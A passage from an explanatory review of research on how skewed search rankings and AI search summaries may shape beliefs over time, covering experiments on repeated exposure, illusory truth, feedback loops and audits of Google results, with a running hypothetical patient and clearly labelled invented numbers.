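Neither the number of biased lists nor their position made a significant difference overall. Position mattered only among people who described themselves as less open to conflicting opinions. In that subgroup, people whose only biased list came first moved 1.27 points towards neutral, compared with 0.50 if it came second, but these groups had only 30 and 38 people. The subgroup results also don't suggest that more bias has more effect, because averaged over positions, people moved 0.85 points towards neutral whether one or two of their lists were biased.

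The large change after the first search is therefore poor evidence about bias. Wang and Liu suggest that people may have seen new arguments at that point, or assumed that the study expected them to change their minds. Regression towards the mean could also have contributed. The researchers excluded people with neutral opinions, and participants began with fairly strong views, so some would probably have given a milder answer the second time whatever they read.

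The study can't rule out accumulation either. No session had three biased lists, so everyone received at least one balanced or opposing list. A list that agrees with someone already near the end of the scale also can't move them much further. Participants also read very little. They had to open at least three results per search, but in the first search they spent only about 10 to 15 seconds on each, while Epstein's participants spent around seven minutes on theirs.

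### What would reconcile the results

The first search changed opinions most in these studies. In Epstein and colleagues' four three-stage experiments, the first exposure produced between 63% and 73% of the final gain in supporters. In Wang and Liu's study, it produced nearly all of the average change. The findings differ on whether further biased searches add anything, and the participants' starting opinions could explain much of that difference. Someone torn between two candidates can switch sides after a slight change in opinion, while a convinced supporter of zoos would need a much larger one.

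The studies also differed in the direction of the bias. Epstein and colleagues favoured a candidate regardless of the participant's opinion, so about half of the people in the biased groups saw a list that went against their first choice. Wang and Liu's biased lists agreed with everyone who saw them. Such lists might work by keeping people from changing their minds, which would barely register as a change of opinion. This could be the more realistic case for someone like Ruth, whose search engine may have learned from her earlier clicks.

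A single experiment could test these explanations by giving everyone six searches on the same question and randomly varying how many of the lists are biased. It would need both undecided people and people with firm opinions, and some lists would have to agree with participants' views while others went against them. Every list would have to use new pages. The researchers would ask for opinions only at the beginning and the end, and score each change by whether it went towards the side the biased lists favoured. If effects accumulate, undecided people who see six biased lists should end up further towards that side than those who see one biased list and five balanced ones. If the first search causes nearly all of the change, whether the first list is biased should matter much more than how many of the others are.

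Such an experiment would need about 800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as large as the one Epstein and colleagues observed. In their groups of 176, there were 11 supporters after one search and 19 after three.

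## How could small skews build up or fade?

In the experiments on repeated exposure, the first biased search changed opinions most and later ones added less. None of those experiments lasted longer than one sitting, so they can't show whether small changes would add up over a year. That depends on the balance between processes that make a page more persuasive than it should be and processes that weaken its influence over time. A simple model shows how much this balance matters.

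### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose Ruth is 50% confident that surgery is the best treatment for her back, and every page she reads favours surgery. The strength of each page as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely she would be to see the page if surgery were best than if it weren't. Ruth treats each page as having a ratio of 1.2. But her search engine would have shown her pages from clinics either way, so the true ratio is 1 and the pages shouldn't change her confidence.

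Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio each time:

odds after a page = odds before it × 1.2

Ruth starts with odds of 1 to 1. After 10 pages her odds are 6.2 to 1 (86% confidence), and after 20 they are 38 to 1 (97%). No single page raises her confidence by more than five percentage points.

Now suppose that part of what she has gained fades before she reads the next page. It is easiest to apply the fading to the logarithm of the odds, because each page then adds the same amount:

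log-odds after a page = (1 − share that fades) × log-odds before it + log(1.2)

| Pages read | Nothing fades | 5% fades between pages | 20% fades | 50% fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 71% | 70% | 65% | 59% |
| 10 | 86% | 81% | 69% | 59% |
| 20 | 97% | 91% | 71% | 59% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 97% | 71% | 59% |

Her confidence levels off when each page adds only as much as she loses before the next one. If a fifth fades between pages, that happens near 71%, which she would reach after five pages if she forgot nothing. Whether the harm keeps growing or reaches a plateau therefore depends on forgetting.

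How often she searches also matters, because people forget as time passes, not as they read more pages. If the influence of a page halves every month, one page a month would leave her 59% sure, one a week 77% sure, and one a day almost certain. All these figures are illustrative, and the 1.2 doesn't come from an experiment. But they show that researchers would have to measure how much each page counts, whether one skewed page leads to another, and how quickly the effect fades.

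### Repetition makes claims seem truer

People tend to judge a statement they have seen before as truer than a new one, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth.

Most experiments on the effect used three repetitions or fewer. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, went up to 27. In their second experiment, 57 people saw obscure trivia statements and rated how interesting they were. A week later they rated the truth of those statements, and of new ones, from 1 to 6:

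| Times seen a week earlier | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

One viewing produced half of the total rise, and nine viewings produced 93% of it. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Beyond nine viewings, the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

This resembles the shrinking gains that Epstein and colleagues found over three biased searches, and it suggests that later pages should count less in the model. If Ruth's second page counted half as much as her first, her third a third as much, and so on, her confidence would be 63% after ten pages and 72% after a hundred, even if she forgot nothing. It would keep rising, but the gains would soon be too small to matter.

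Hassan and Barber showed all the repetitions in about an hour. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel came closer to ordinary life by texting 435 Americans five statements a day for 15 days. On the sixteenth day, participants rated the truth of statements they had seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the rating as a viewing. Each doubling of viewings raised the truth rating by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. True statements scored almost a point higher than false ones overall, but repetition raised both by the same amount.

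The effect is real but smaller than older work suggested. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that had apparently gone unpublished, they estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations overall and 0.17 for news headlines.

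They also found that rewording a claim didn't significantly weaken the effect, so Ruth gets no protection from each clinic making the point in its own words. However, the effect nearly disappeared (0.10) when people had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they saw it. Someone searching for an answer, unlike someone scrolling through text messages, is presumably already making a similar judgment. Ye and colleagues add that this protection seems to last only about two days, so it might help Ruth on the evening she searches but not a month later.

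*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that repetition makes a claim seem truer even to people who reject the general position behind it. But a higher truth rating for one sentence doesn't show that someone's view of medicine has changed, and none of these studies tracked what participants later did or what else they came to believe.

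### Do successful searches teach people to trust high ranks?

Repeated searches could also build trust in the ranking itself, rather than belief in any particular claim. When someone types "speed test" or "nfl scores", the right page comes first. Epstein and his colleagues Michael Lothringer and Vanessa Zankich argue that thousands of such searches work like operant conditioning, in which rewards strengthen a habit. In their account, people learn to trust the top result on easy questions, and then also trust it on questions that have no simple answer.

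They tested the idea on 551 American voters in an experiment published in 2024. Epstein (2023) had attached the accepted manuscript to testimony for the US Senate. Everyone first used a search engine to answer five factual questions. The correct answer was always in the first result for the high-trust group, but could be anywhere except the first two results for the low-trust group. Both groups then searched for information about political candidates, using rankings that favoured one of them. Preferences shifted towards the favoured candidate at a rate of 34.6% in the high-trust group and 17.1% in the low-trust group (p = 0.001).

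Five searches seemed to halve the effect of a biased ranking, which suggests that trust in rank is easy to change, but the analysis has a serious weakness. It covered only the 355 people who answered all five questions correctly, and finding the answers was probably harder in the low-trust group. The people who succeeded there may have been more careful readers to begin with, in which case they would have resisted the biased ranking without any training. Epstein and Robertson's earlier conference presentation, *Why Is the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) So Large?* (2016), gave 44.2% for the high-trust group and the same 17.1% for the low-trust group. The size of the gap may therefore depend on whom the analysis includes.

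The experiment is also better evidence that trust can be lost than that it builds up. Participants had already spent years doing ordinary searches, so five more easy successes can't have taught the high-trust group much. Only the low-trust group had an unusual experience. In their paper on voice assistants, Epstein and colleagues describe what appears to be this experiment as one in which trust "was temporarily broken".

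The claim that ordinary searches provide this training relies on the abstract's statement that 86% of searches are for simple facts. That figure comes from a list of the 100 most common search terms, 86 of which were one or two words long and led to simple facts or particular websites. The most common terms are likely simpler than the rest, so the share among all searches is probably lower. Many of these terms also name the website the person wants, and finding Facebook at the top when you type "facebook" doesn't teach you much about whether high-ranking pages are true.

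Others have tested whether a high rank makes a page seem more trustworthy. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023), in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, showed 3,196 Americans lists of ten results for questions about Covid-19, such as whether vaccines are safe for children. The accurate results were in random order. Participants clicked the result they would use to find the answer, then rated how much they trusted one to three results. Each step down the list cut the odds of a click by 16%. Rank had no detectable effect on trust, even when the websites were unfamiliar or medical opinion was divided.

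Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that people expect the top results to be the most relevant, not the most truthful. This can be reconciled with the conditioning experiment if people learn a habit of opening whatever comes first. Ruth would then read mostly clinics' pages without deciding that their rank made them credible, and the content of those pages would persuade her. That also fits the earlier evidence that rankings influence people mainly through what they open.

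The null result is also limited because participants rated single results whose rank researchers had just shuffled, and nobody measured whether their trust in the search engine as a whole had grown over the years. The Glasgow participants, who overlooked a planted page after a series of good rankings, may have had that broader trust in the system.

### Pages that share an origin

A reader who trusts each page no more than she should can still become overconfident by counting the same evidence several times. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* with a task that has a correct answer. Participants estimated an unknown number from four noisy signals. In one version, they saw the four signals separately. In the other, they saw the first signal and three reports that each averaged it with one of the other signals.

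Suppose the first signal is 40 and the other three are each 10. The best estimate is their average, 17.5. In the second version, each of the three reports would be 25, the average of 40 and 10. Someone who averages 40, 25, 25 and 25 gets 28.75, which is too high because the first signal is part of all four numbers. Participants could have undone the averaging with simple arithmetic, and some did, but many treated the reports as independent.

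In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found a similar mistake with news articles. People who read several articles supporting an economic claim were about as confident in it when all the articles relied on one primary source as when each had its own. Twenty clinic pages that draw on one press release could affect Ruth in the same way. In the model, the first page might warrant a ratio of 1.2, but each copy warrants only 1.

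People also tend to overlook evidence that never reached them. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Enke filtered the information participants received so that they mostly saw signals agreeing with their first impression. Participants knew how the filter worked and could have allowed for the missing signals, but many formed their beliefs as if they had seen a fair sample.

Participants in both of Enke's experiments were told the rules. A search engine doesn't show why a page is missing or which pages copied each other, so Ruth's task is harder than theirs. But drawing people's attention to the shared signal reduced the mistake in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments, which suggests that people can correct for it but don't think to.

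### When trust and belief raise each other

How much people trust a source affects how far they believe its claims, but those claims also affect their trust. Bovens and Hartmann analyse this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) using a source that is either reliable and tells the truth or unreliable and answers at random.

Suppose Ruth thinks a clinic's website has a 50% chance of being reliable, and it makes a claim she already considers 60% likely. A reliable site would make the claim only if it were true, so she would give it a 60% chance of doing so. An unreliable site would make the claim half the time, whether or not it were true. Bayes' rule raises her confidence in the claim to 82% and her trust in the site to 55%. If she had considered the claim only 40% likely, her confidence would still have risen, to 67%, but her trust would have fallen to 44%.

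A site that keeps making plausible claims therefore gains trust without anyone checking them. Each claim that Ruth considers 60% likely multiplies the odds that the site is reliable by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. After ten different such claims, her trust has risen from 50% to 86%. If the site then makes a claim she considers only 20% likely, she will be 77% confident that it is true, compared with 43% if it had been the first thing she read there.

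Every step in this calculation is rational as long as Ruth's initial sense of what is plausible came from somewhere else. If she got it from other clinics' websites, she is using the clinics' claims to support one another and counting the same evidence twice.

The outcome also depends on what kind of unreliability Ruth suspects. If she thinks an unreliable site would praise surgery whatever the truth, as a clinic selling surgery would, rather than answer at random, then such a site is more likely to make a pro-surgery claim (100%) than a reliable site is (60%). Each such claim therefore lowers her trust, and the spiral reverses.

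There is some evidence that trust and belief move together after a search. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, rankings that favoured one viewpoint changed participants' opinions, how persuasive they found that viewpoint and how much they trusted it. The experiment measured all three together after one search, so it can't show that greater trust made people believe more the next time they searched.

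### From beliefs to queries and from clicks to rankings

So far the skew in Ruth's results hasn't depended on her beliefs, but her beliefs also affect what she types. Someone who already favours surgery may search for "best back surgeon" instead of "back pain treatment". This tendency of queries to reflect what people already think is called the narrow search effect.

White and Horvitz (2015), in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, measured people's beliefs about the effectiveness of medical treatments before, during and after they searched, and compared those beliefs with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials. They found signs of confirmation bias, in which people favour information that agrees with them, and of anchoring, in which people adjust too little from where they started. Anchoring slows the early build-up of a false belief, but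 it also makes the belief harder to dislodge once someone holds it.

Searching can strengthen a false belief even when the person wants to check it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles, some of them false. Encouraging people to search online before judging a false article made them more likely to believe it, by about a fifth in the first experiment. A browser extension recorded what participants saw, and the effect appeared mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. People could get such results by copying an article's headline into the search box, because other unreliable sites had repeated the same words.

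This is strong evidence that a belief, or at least a story, can shape a query that then returns support for it. But each participant was searching about an article the researchers had supplied, so the experiments show only one round of this feedback, not whether each search makes the next one worse. Searching also increased belief in true articles from low-quality sources, which is an improvement.

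A second loop passes through the search engine. Search companies use clicks to train their rankers, and a result's position influences how often people click it. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this influence in *An engine not a camera*. They built a browser extension that rearranged people's search results at random, to separate the effect of a result's position from that of its content.

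The experiment on Covid-19 searches shows what could go wrong if a company ignored this. The odds of a click fell by 16% with each place, so the tenth result had about a fifth of the first result's odds. The order was random, so none of that difference reflected quality. A ranker that treated clicks as a measure of quality would score the top pages higher, keep them there, and collect more clicks that seemed to confirm the scores.

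Engineers can correct for this problem by giving more weight to clicks on results that few people look at. The correction can't help a page that never appears, because that page has no clicks to reweight. If patients' accounts of back pain start outside Ruth's results, clicks by people like her can't add them.

Epstein and Robertson's 2015 paper, which Epstein reprinted with his testimony, models the two loops together, with voters' preferences and search rankings affecting each other once a day for a year. Either process alone raises support for a candidate slowly, but together they raise it much faster. The curves are hypothetical and use no data. The equation also has no term for forgetting, the same omission that made Ruth's confidence climb to near certainty.

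### How quickly does the effect fade?

The best evidence on fading comes from the illusory truth effect. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) repeated statements to 567 people immediately, a day later, a week later or a month later, and found the effect at all four intervals. Fazio and colleagues report that the effect is largest when the repetition comes within minutes and smaller after days or weeks. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the average effect was 0.46 standard deviations with no delay and 0.25 after more than a week. Those averages come from different studies with different methods, so they give only a rough idea of how fast the effect fades.

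In Fazio and colleagues' text-message study, some statements arrived on consecutive days just before the final survey, while others arrived the same number of times but spread over the whole period. If familiarity faded quickly, the recent statements should have seemed clearly truer, but the researchers found no significant difference. Spacing can strengthen memory, which may have offset some fading, but most of the effect still seems unlikely to disappear within a few days.

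This makes the columns with little fading somewhat more plausible for Ruth than the last one, at least if she searches about her back every week. But the experiments show only that familiarity with a sentence lasts. An opinion about surgery might fade faster, since she can forget the arguments, or more slowly, since she may have told her family about it and booked an appointment.

### Suspicion and contrary sources

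Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system stated up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers think they were being persuaded, so they trusted the speaker less and resisted the claim. A clinic's page that mentions surgery in every paragraph might have this effect on Ruth. Twenty pages by different clinics probably wouldn't, because no single author appears to be pushing surgery.

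It is less clear how suspicion affects a ranking's influence. In Epstein and Robertson's large online study, the few people who noticed the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than the rest did. Epstein and Robertson suggest this may be because people trust search order so much that noticing the bias confirms the candidate's superiority. But the difference may well be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for vote manipulation power among the rest (32.6 to 40.1%) lies entirely within the interval for those who noticed (32.4 to 57.6%).

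External warnings have clearer effects. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) added bias alerts to skewed rankings. The alerts reduced the shift in opinion and led people to spend more time on lower results. Only alternating the results between the two sides removed the shift completely.

Making people suspicious of all results can also do damage. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues put a banner above the results warning that the sources' reputations were unknown, trust in accurate results fell by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, while trust in false ones, already low, didn't change. Specific corrections seem to work better. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, repeated statements seemed less true than new ones if people had received some sign that the repeated statements were false, such as feedback after reading them. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, but that finding is based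 on only five results.

Contrary pages push a reader's confidence back, but they don't necessarily stop a mild skew from building up. The skew is dangerous only if its effects last. Suppose 60 of Ruth's next hundred pages favour surgery and 40 oppose it, and she gives each the same weight. If she forgets nothing, the 20 extra pages still take her confidence in surgery from 50% to 97%. If a fifth of the accumulated effect fades between pages, her confidence stays around 55%, moving up and down with whatever she read last.

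One strong contrary source can count for more than many weak ones. If ten clinic pages have raised Ruth's confidence to 86%, and her doctor then tells her something she treats as ten to one against surgery, it drops to 38%. If none of this fades, another ten clinic pages would bring it back to 79%. So her belief at the end of the year would depend on how often she talks to her doctor as well as what the search engine shows her.

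## Are real search results skewed the same way over time?

In the model of Ruth's beliefs, the pages she read kept favouring surgery all year. A real search engine would have that effect only if its skew persisted from one query to the next. Checking this directly would require a record of everything one person saw over many months, with each source or viewpoint labelled. Most audits instead send a fixed set of queries from clean browsers over a few days. *Novelty in News Search* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023) cites only a few studies that followed results over time. One collected results daily and found them relatively stable.

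### The same sources for everybody

For *More of the Same?* (2023), Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis paid 1,598 Americans in May 2019 to search Google, Google News, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter while signed in to their own accounts. Each person typed one assigned query ("immigration", "crime", "Trump" or "state Republicans") and pasted the top three links into a form. The researchers called results highly homogeneous if liberals, moderates and conservatives shared at least three of the four sources they saw most. All five platforms met this standard for every query. On Google News, for example, "immigration" brought up *The New York Times* for 94% of liberals and 85% of conservatives.

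Location made slightly more difference. Ordinary Google results were only moderately similar across regions, mainly because people who typed "state Republicans" got the website of their own state's party.

Of the three imaginary engines, these results look most like S, which favours the same group for everybody, and least like U, which gives each user a different lasting tilt. They don't rule out U, because the test compared groups and could miss individual tilts unrelated to politics or region. Only 14.5% of the participants were conservative, and the researchers couldn't verify that people had signed in.

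Each participant also used a single query, so nobody's results could show a pattern across topics. However, the kind of source people saw depended more on the platform than on the query. Google's ordinary results favoured reference sites and official websites, YouTube favoured national television networks, and Twitter often favoured individual journalists. Someone who always starts from the same platform would probably keep seeing the same kind of source.

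Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, report similar evidence from a much larger collection of queries. They sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. On the 7,583 result pages that carried an AI summary, five websites supplied 39% of the ordinary links. This figure overstates how alike the sources were, because social platforms supplied 41% of the links and each hosts millions of authors. More than a third of these pages were about sport, which Ruth may never search for.

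Search results can stay concentrated in the same few sources while the individual pages change. Ulloa and colleagues collected news results from five search engines every 21 minutes around the 2020 US election. New items appeared more often for election queries than for settled subjects such as "first world war". But they counted any new headline or web address as a new item, so an engine that kept returning new articles from the same newspapers would score well on novelty.

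The favoured sources can change too. In a similar study from 2016, Fox News hardly appeared on Google News, but by 2019 it came up almost as often across the five platforms as *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. National outlets still dominated. Gizmodo reported on an audit of local news in which Google's top result was a national outlet 74% of the time, whether the search came from a county with many local papers or one with none. So a shortage of local papers can't fully explain why national outlets so often rank first.

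### Whose country writes about a place?

The Glasgow workshop participants objected to a Western tilt, and there is some evidence of one on Google. *Digital hegemonies* (Ballatore, Graham and Sen, 2017) examined where the pages in Google's results about capital cities came from. According to Dempsey's summary in *Digital Hegemony*, searches about the capitals of wealthy, well-connected countries were more likely to return local pages. Those countries also supplied many of the pages about other places. For 61 countries, the United States supplied over half of the content on Google's first page.

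Because the pattern covers dozens of cities, the results are skewed across queries, at least for one type of query. Someone who looked up several of those 61 countries would read mostly American pages about each one. Even if every page were accurate and useful, the reader would learn more about how the places look from abroad than about how their residents describe them.

A publisher's country is only a rough guide to its perspective. An American website may carry the work of local authors, and a local tourist board may write entirely for foreigners. As with the famous doctors in the Glasgow workshops, the figures don't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of which pages were available. They also describe sources, so they can't show whether readers' ideas about these places changed.

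### Gender in image search

The clearest evidence of a skew across thousands of queries comes from image searches. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, searched Google Images for 3,495 occupations and social roles, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and collected the top 100 pictures for each. They hired 6,392 people to label the faces as male or female. Across the 685 occupations they could compare with US census figures, the average occupation was 54% male in the census and 57.5% male in the pictures.

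That difference is small, but it was widespread. They ran the searches from New York with fresh accounts and got similar results when they repeated them from five other cities, including Bangalore and Singapore. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault and his co-authors later found that online images and videos also show women as younger than men across occupations, although census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men.

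Google's ranking is probably not the main cause. The pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo sites. The researchers attribute the skew partly to what people choose to display on those sites.

They also tested the effect on viewers in a preregistered experiment with 423 Americans. Participants in one group each searched Google for pictures of 22 occupations, those in another searched Google News for written descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male. Ratings in the picture group were 0.06 further from neutral than in either of the other groups. For "model", the average was −0.62 after pictures and −0.32 after text.

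Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group's bias was 0.11 points stronger than the control group's (p = 0.005), though not significantly stronger than the text group's (p = 0.09). Three days later, the picture group was still the only one that differed from the control group.

This test comes closer to measuring a belief that spans many topics than the experiments on repeated biased searches do, because no single search was about whether men belong in science. Guilbeault and colleagues call the result suggestive, because psychologists disagree about how reliable such tests are. Everyone did 22 searches, so the experiment can't show whether later searches added to the effect of the first. It also compared pictures with text, not skewed pictures with balanced ones. Even among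 people who had found gendered descriptions, those with pictures gave stronger ratings (0.41) than those with text (0.35), so the medium probably caused part of the effect.

The queries a search engine suggests can also introduce skew before any results appear. In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) entered the names of 55 German politicians into Google, then entered each suggestion to get further suggestions, down to eight levels. Suggestions for women were slightly more about politics and less about places than those for men. This is weak evidence, since both differences were close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.045 and 0.022). As with rankings, a single list can't reveal such a skew, so Haak and Schaer needed over 21,000 suggestions to look for it.

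### What people see and what they choose

If the skew in a person's reading comes from their own choices, changing the ranking may not reduce it much. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of ranking and choice in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, which *Nature* published in 2023 under another title. They recruited Americans to install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. It recorded 105,327 result pages for 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 for 459 people in 2020, or roughly 380 and 500 pages per person. These records are much closer to a log of Ruth's year than those from any of the other audits.

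They scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). They compared the sites people saw on Google, the ones they visited within a minute of seeing the results, and all the news sites they visited by any route. The table gives the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
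| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what people saw was about as large as the difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. That small gap largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, other demographics and the words in people's queries. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' choices, more than Google's algorithm, drive partisan news reading.

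This is good evidence against an engine like U that sorts people by party, but it doesn't rule out other ways a skew could persist. A tilt that both parties share, like S's, creates no gap between them, and personal tilts unrelated to party average out. The extension also recorded only the first page of results on desktop computers, and the scores were for whole websites, so two very different articles in the same newspaper got the same score.

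Only 0.7% of result pages in 2020 included an unreliable news site, down from 2% in 2018. A quarter of participants accounted for 90% of the unreliable news seen on Google in 2020, so an average across all participants is a poor measure of what the most exposed people see.

Seeing and choosing are also harder to separate than in the table, because people choose their queries before Google shows them anything. In *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms*, Slechten and colleagues studied the whole process, from first query to final page. Participants steered towards information that fitted their prior beliefs, even when the researchers manipulated the rankings. Zumofen (2022), in *What Drives the Selection of Political Information on Google*, found less evidence of this on a mock results page. Swiss citizens paid some attention to the text of the results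 but were more inclined to pick the top result, regardless of its source.

Both findings could be right if people express their beliefs mainly through the query and then click near the top. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, give a similar explanation and add that algorithms answer such queries so narrowly that other information rarely appears. But the evidence on queries is mixed. Bruns (2025) summarises a conference talk by Victoria Vziatysheva under the heading *No Evidence for Selective Exposure in Search Query Formulations*. Whether queries reveal beliefs may depend on the topic, since someone looking up an election has less reason to reveal an opinion than someone looking up "best back surgeon".

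Search can also widen what people read. *Digital Technologies and Selective Exposure* (Cardenal, Aguilar-Paredes and colleagues, 2019) used web-tracking data from Spain to compare routes to the news. Going straight to a news site increased people's tendency to read outlets that matched their views, while arriving through Google reduced it. The size of the effect depended strongly on ideology.

This fits the concentration Nechushtai and colleagues found. If Google sends everyone to the same large outlets, a loyal reader of one partisan newspaper will see more variety than before, but small or local outlets will still get almost no readers. Google may therefore offer more variety than a person's usual reading and still fall well short of a fair sample.

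### The dispute over political bias

Donald Trump has accused Google of drawing 96% of its results for news about him from left-wing national media, which would suggest deliberate manipulation. Other Republican politicians and conservative commentators also say that large platforms suppress right-leaning sources. Nechushtai and colleagues dispute this, because Fox News was among the three news organisations their participants saw most.

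Fox News's prominence doesn't rule out a skew against conservative outlets, since one could do well while many others do badly. Ulloa and colleagues cite earlier audits that found a modest left lean in Google's results, usually by scoring the source rather than the article. But Robertson and colleagues point out that a score below zero on their scale means only that Democrats on Twitter shared the source more than Republicans did, not that the source is biased to the left. *The New York Times* scores −0.26 and *The Washington Post* −0.23, so a ranker that favoured large national newspapers would seem to lean left even if it took no account of politics.

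A company that deliberately favoured the left could produce the same scores, so audits of results can measure a lean but can't establish a motive. The same is true of shifts to the right. Nechushtai and colleagues raise the possibility that platforms gave conservative outlets more prominence in response to complaints, but think it equally plausible that their users had changed or that some outlets had become better at getting the algorithm to surface them.

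The most recent evidence leans the opposite way from Trump's complaint. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries. They found that AI answers cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary results did. They also found that in 2024 Google gave AI summaries for 51% of health queries in the countries that had them, but for only 1% of Covid queries, which looks like a deliberate decision about a sensitive subject. A year later the figure for Covid was 66%.

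Aral and colleagues link this change to an executive order Trump signed in January 2025 against government pressure on platforms. With data from only two periods, they can't show that the order caused the change, and Google may instead have become more confident in its summaries. But the jump shows how quickly a company can change what people see on a subject, so it's risky to assume that any skew will stay constant for a year.

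### When one answer replaces ten links

A biased list can leave pages out or put them in a misleading order. A summary can also be skewed in how much it takes from each page, how certain it sounds and whether it mentions that the pages disagree. Whether Ruth gets a summary depends heavily on how she phrases her query. In Xu and colleagues' sample, summaries appeared for 9.5% of ordinary queries, 65% of queries phrased as questions and 84% of queries beginning with "how".

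Studies disagree about whether AI summaries use a narrower range of sources than ordinary search results. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers linked less often to little-visited websites. Xu and colleagues found that the five most cited sites accounted for 20% of citations in AI summaries, about half the top five's share of ordinary links. Both findings could be true if summaries draw on many medium-sized sites and few small ones. The studies conflict more directly over quality. Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sources in AI answers than in ordinary results, while Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited by AI summaries were more credible on average (0.73 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). The studies used different ratings, queries and dates, so the conflict may reflect their methods or a real improvement.

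Even good sources don't guarantee varied answers. Aral and colleagues found that the text of AI answers was less varied than that of ordinary search results in every category of query. The difference remained after a single model paraphrased both, so writing style alone didn't explain it.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, looked more closely at how sources are turned into summaries. They ran 11,000 real queries through five systems: ordinary Google search, Google's AI summaries, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, and Perplexity. Social media and forums supplied 13.4% of the citations in ordinary Google results, 8.5% in Google's AI summaries and 0.1% in GPT's answers. When the AI systems did cite these sources, they used them less than other sources, by up to 22 percentage points. Wikipedia and longer pages contributed more than their share.

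This matters for Ruth because patients often use forums to describe living with a bad back. A summary could cite a forum but use almost nothing from it. Anyone who counted citations, including an auditor using an exposure measure, would conclude that the summary reflected what patients said.

Huang and colleagues also report that searching the web removes hedging from AI answers while preserving confident language, but their figures show both falling. Tentative words such as "maybe" made up 2.5% of GPT's text when it answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched first, and 1.0% of Google's AI summaries. Expressions of certainty made up 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.5%, so tentative words remained at least twice as common. The comparison is only between machine-written answers, so it doesn't show that a summary sounds more certain than the pages Ruth would otherwise have read.

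The wording of a query can affect the answer too. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (January 2026), Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared neutral searches with ones that hinted at a belief, such as "15 minute city segregation". Conspiracy theorists regard the 15-minute city, an urban planning idea, as a scheme for controlling residents. Most of the AI summaries rejected the conspiracy theories, though briefly, but 12.5% of those about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Google replied that the summaries are meant to match web content to the words in the query, as ordinary search does, and that the vast majority are accurate.

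Ruth would find a skew harder to notice in a summary than in a list. A list shows her ten website names, and if every one is a clinic she may wonder why. A summary merges the same clinics' claims into one text, with the sources already chosen for her. Reading the ordinary results underneath wouldn't fully reveal the skew, because 30% of the websites that Google's summaries cite don't appear there. She could open the cited pages, which few people do, and check each claim. Xu and colleagues used a language model to check 98,020 claims this way. The cited pages contradicted or gave conflicting support to 4% of the claims, and another 7% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve.

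None of these audits followed one person's summaries over time, so they can't show whether a given user's answers keep leaning the same way. They suggest one way this could happen without personalisation. GPT with web search and ordinary Google search shared only about 40 of their 100 most-cited websites, while Google's summaries and its ordinary results shared about 81. If Ruth always uses the same system, her choice of system could work like the coin toss in U, giving her different sources from her neighbour's for as long as she keeps using it.

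## What happens over weeks and months in daily life?

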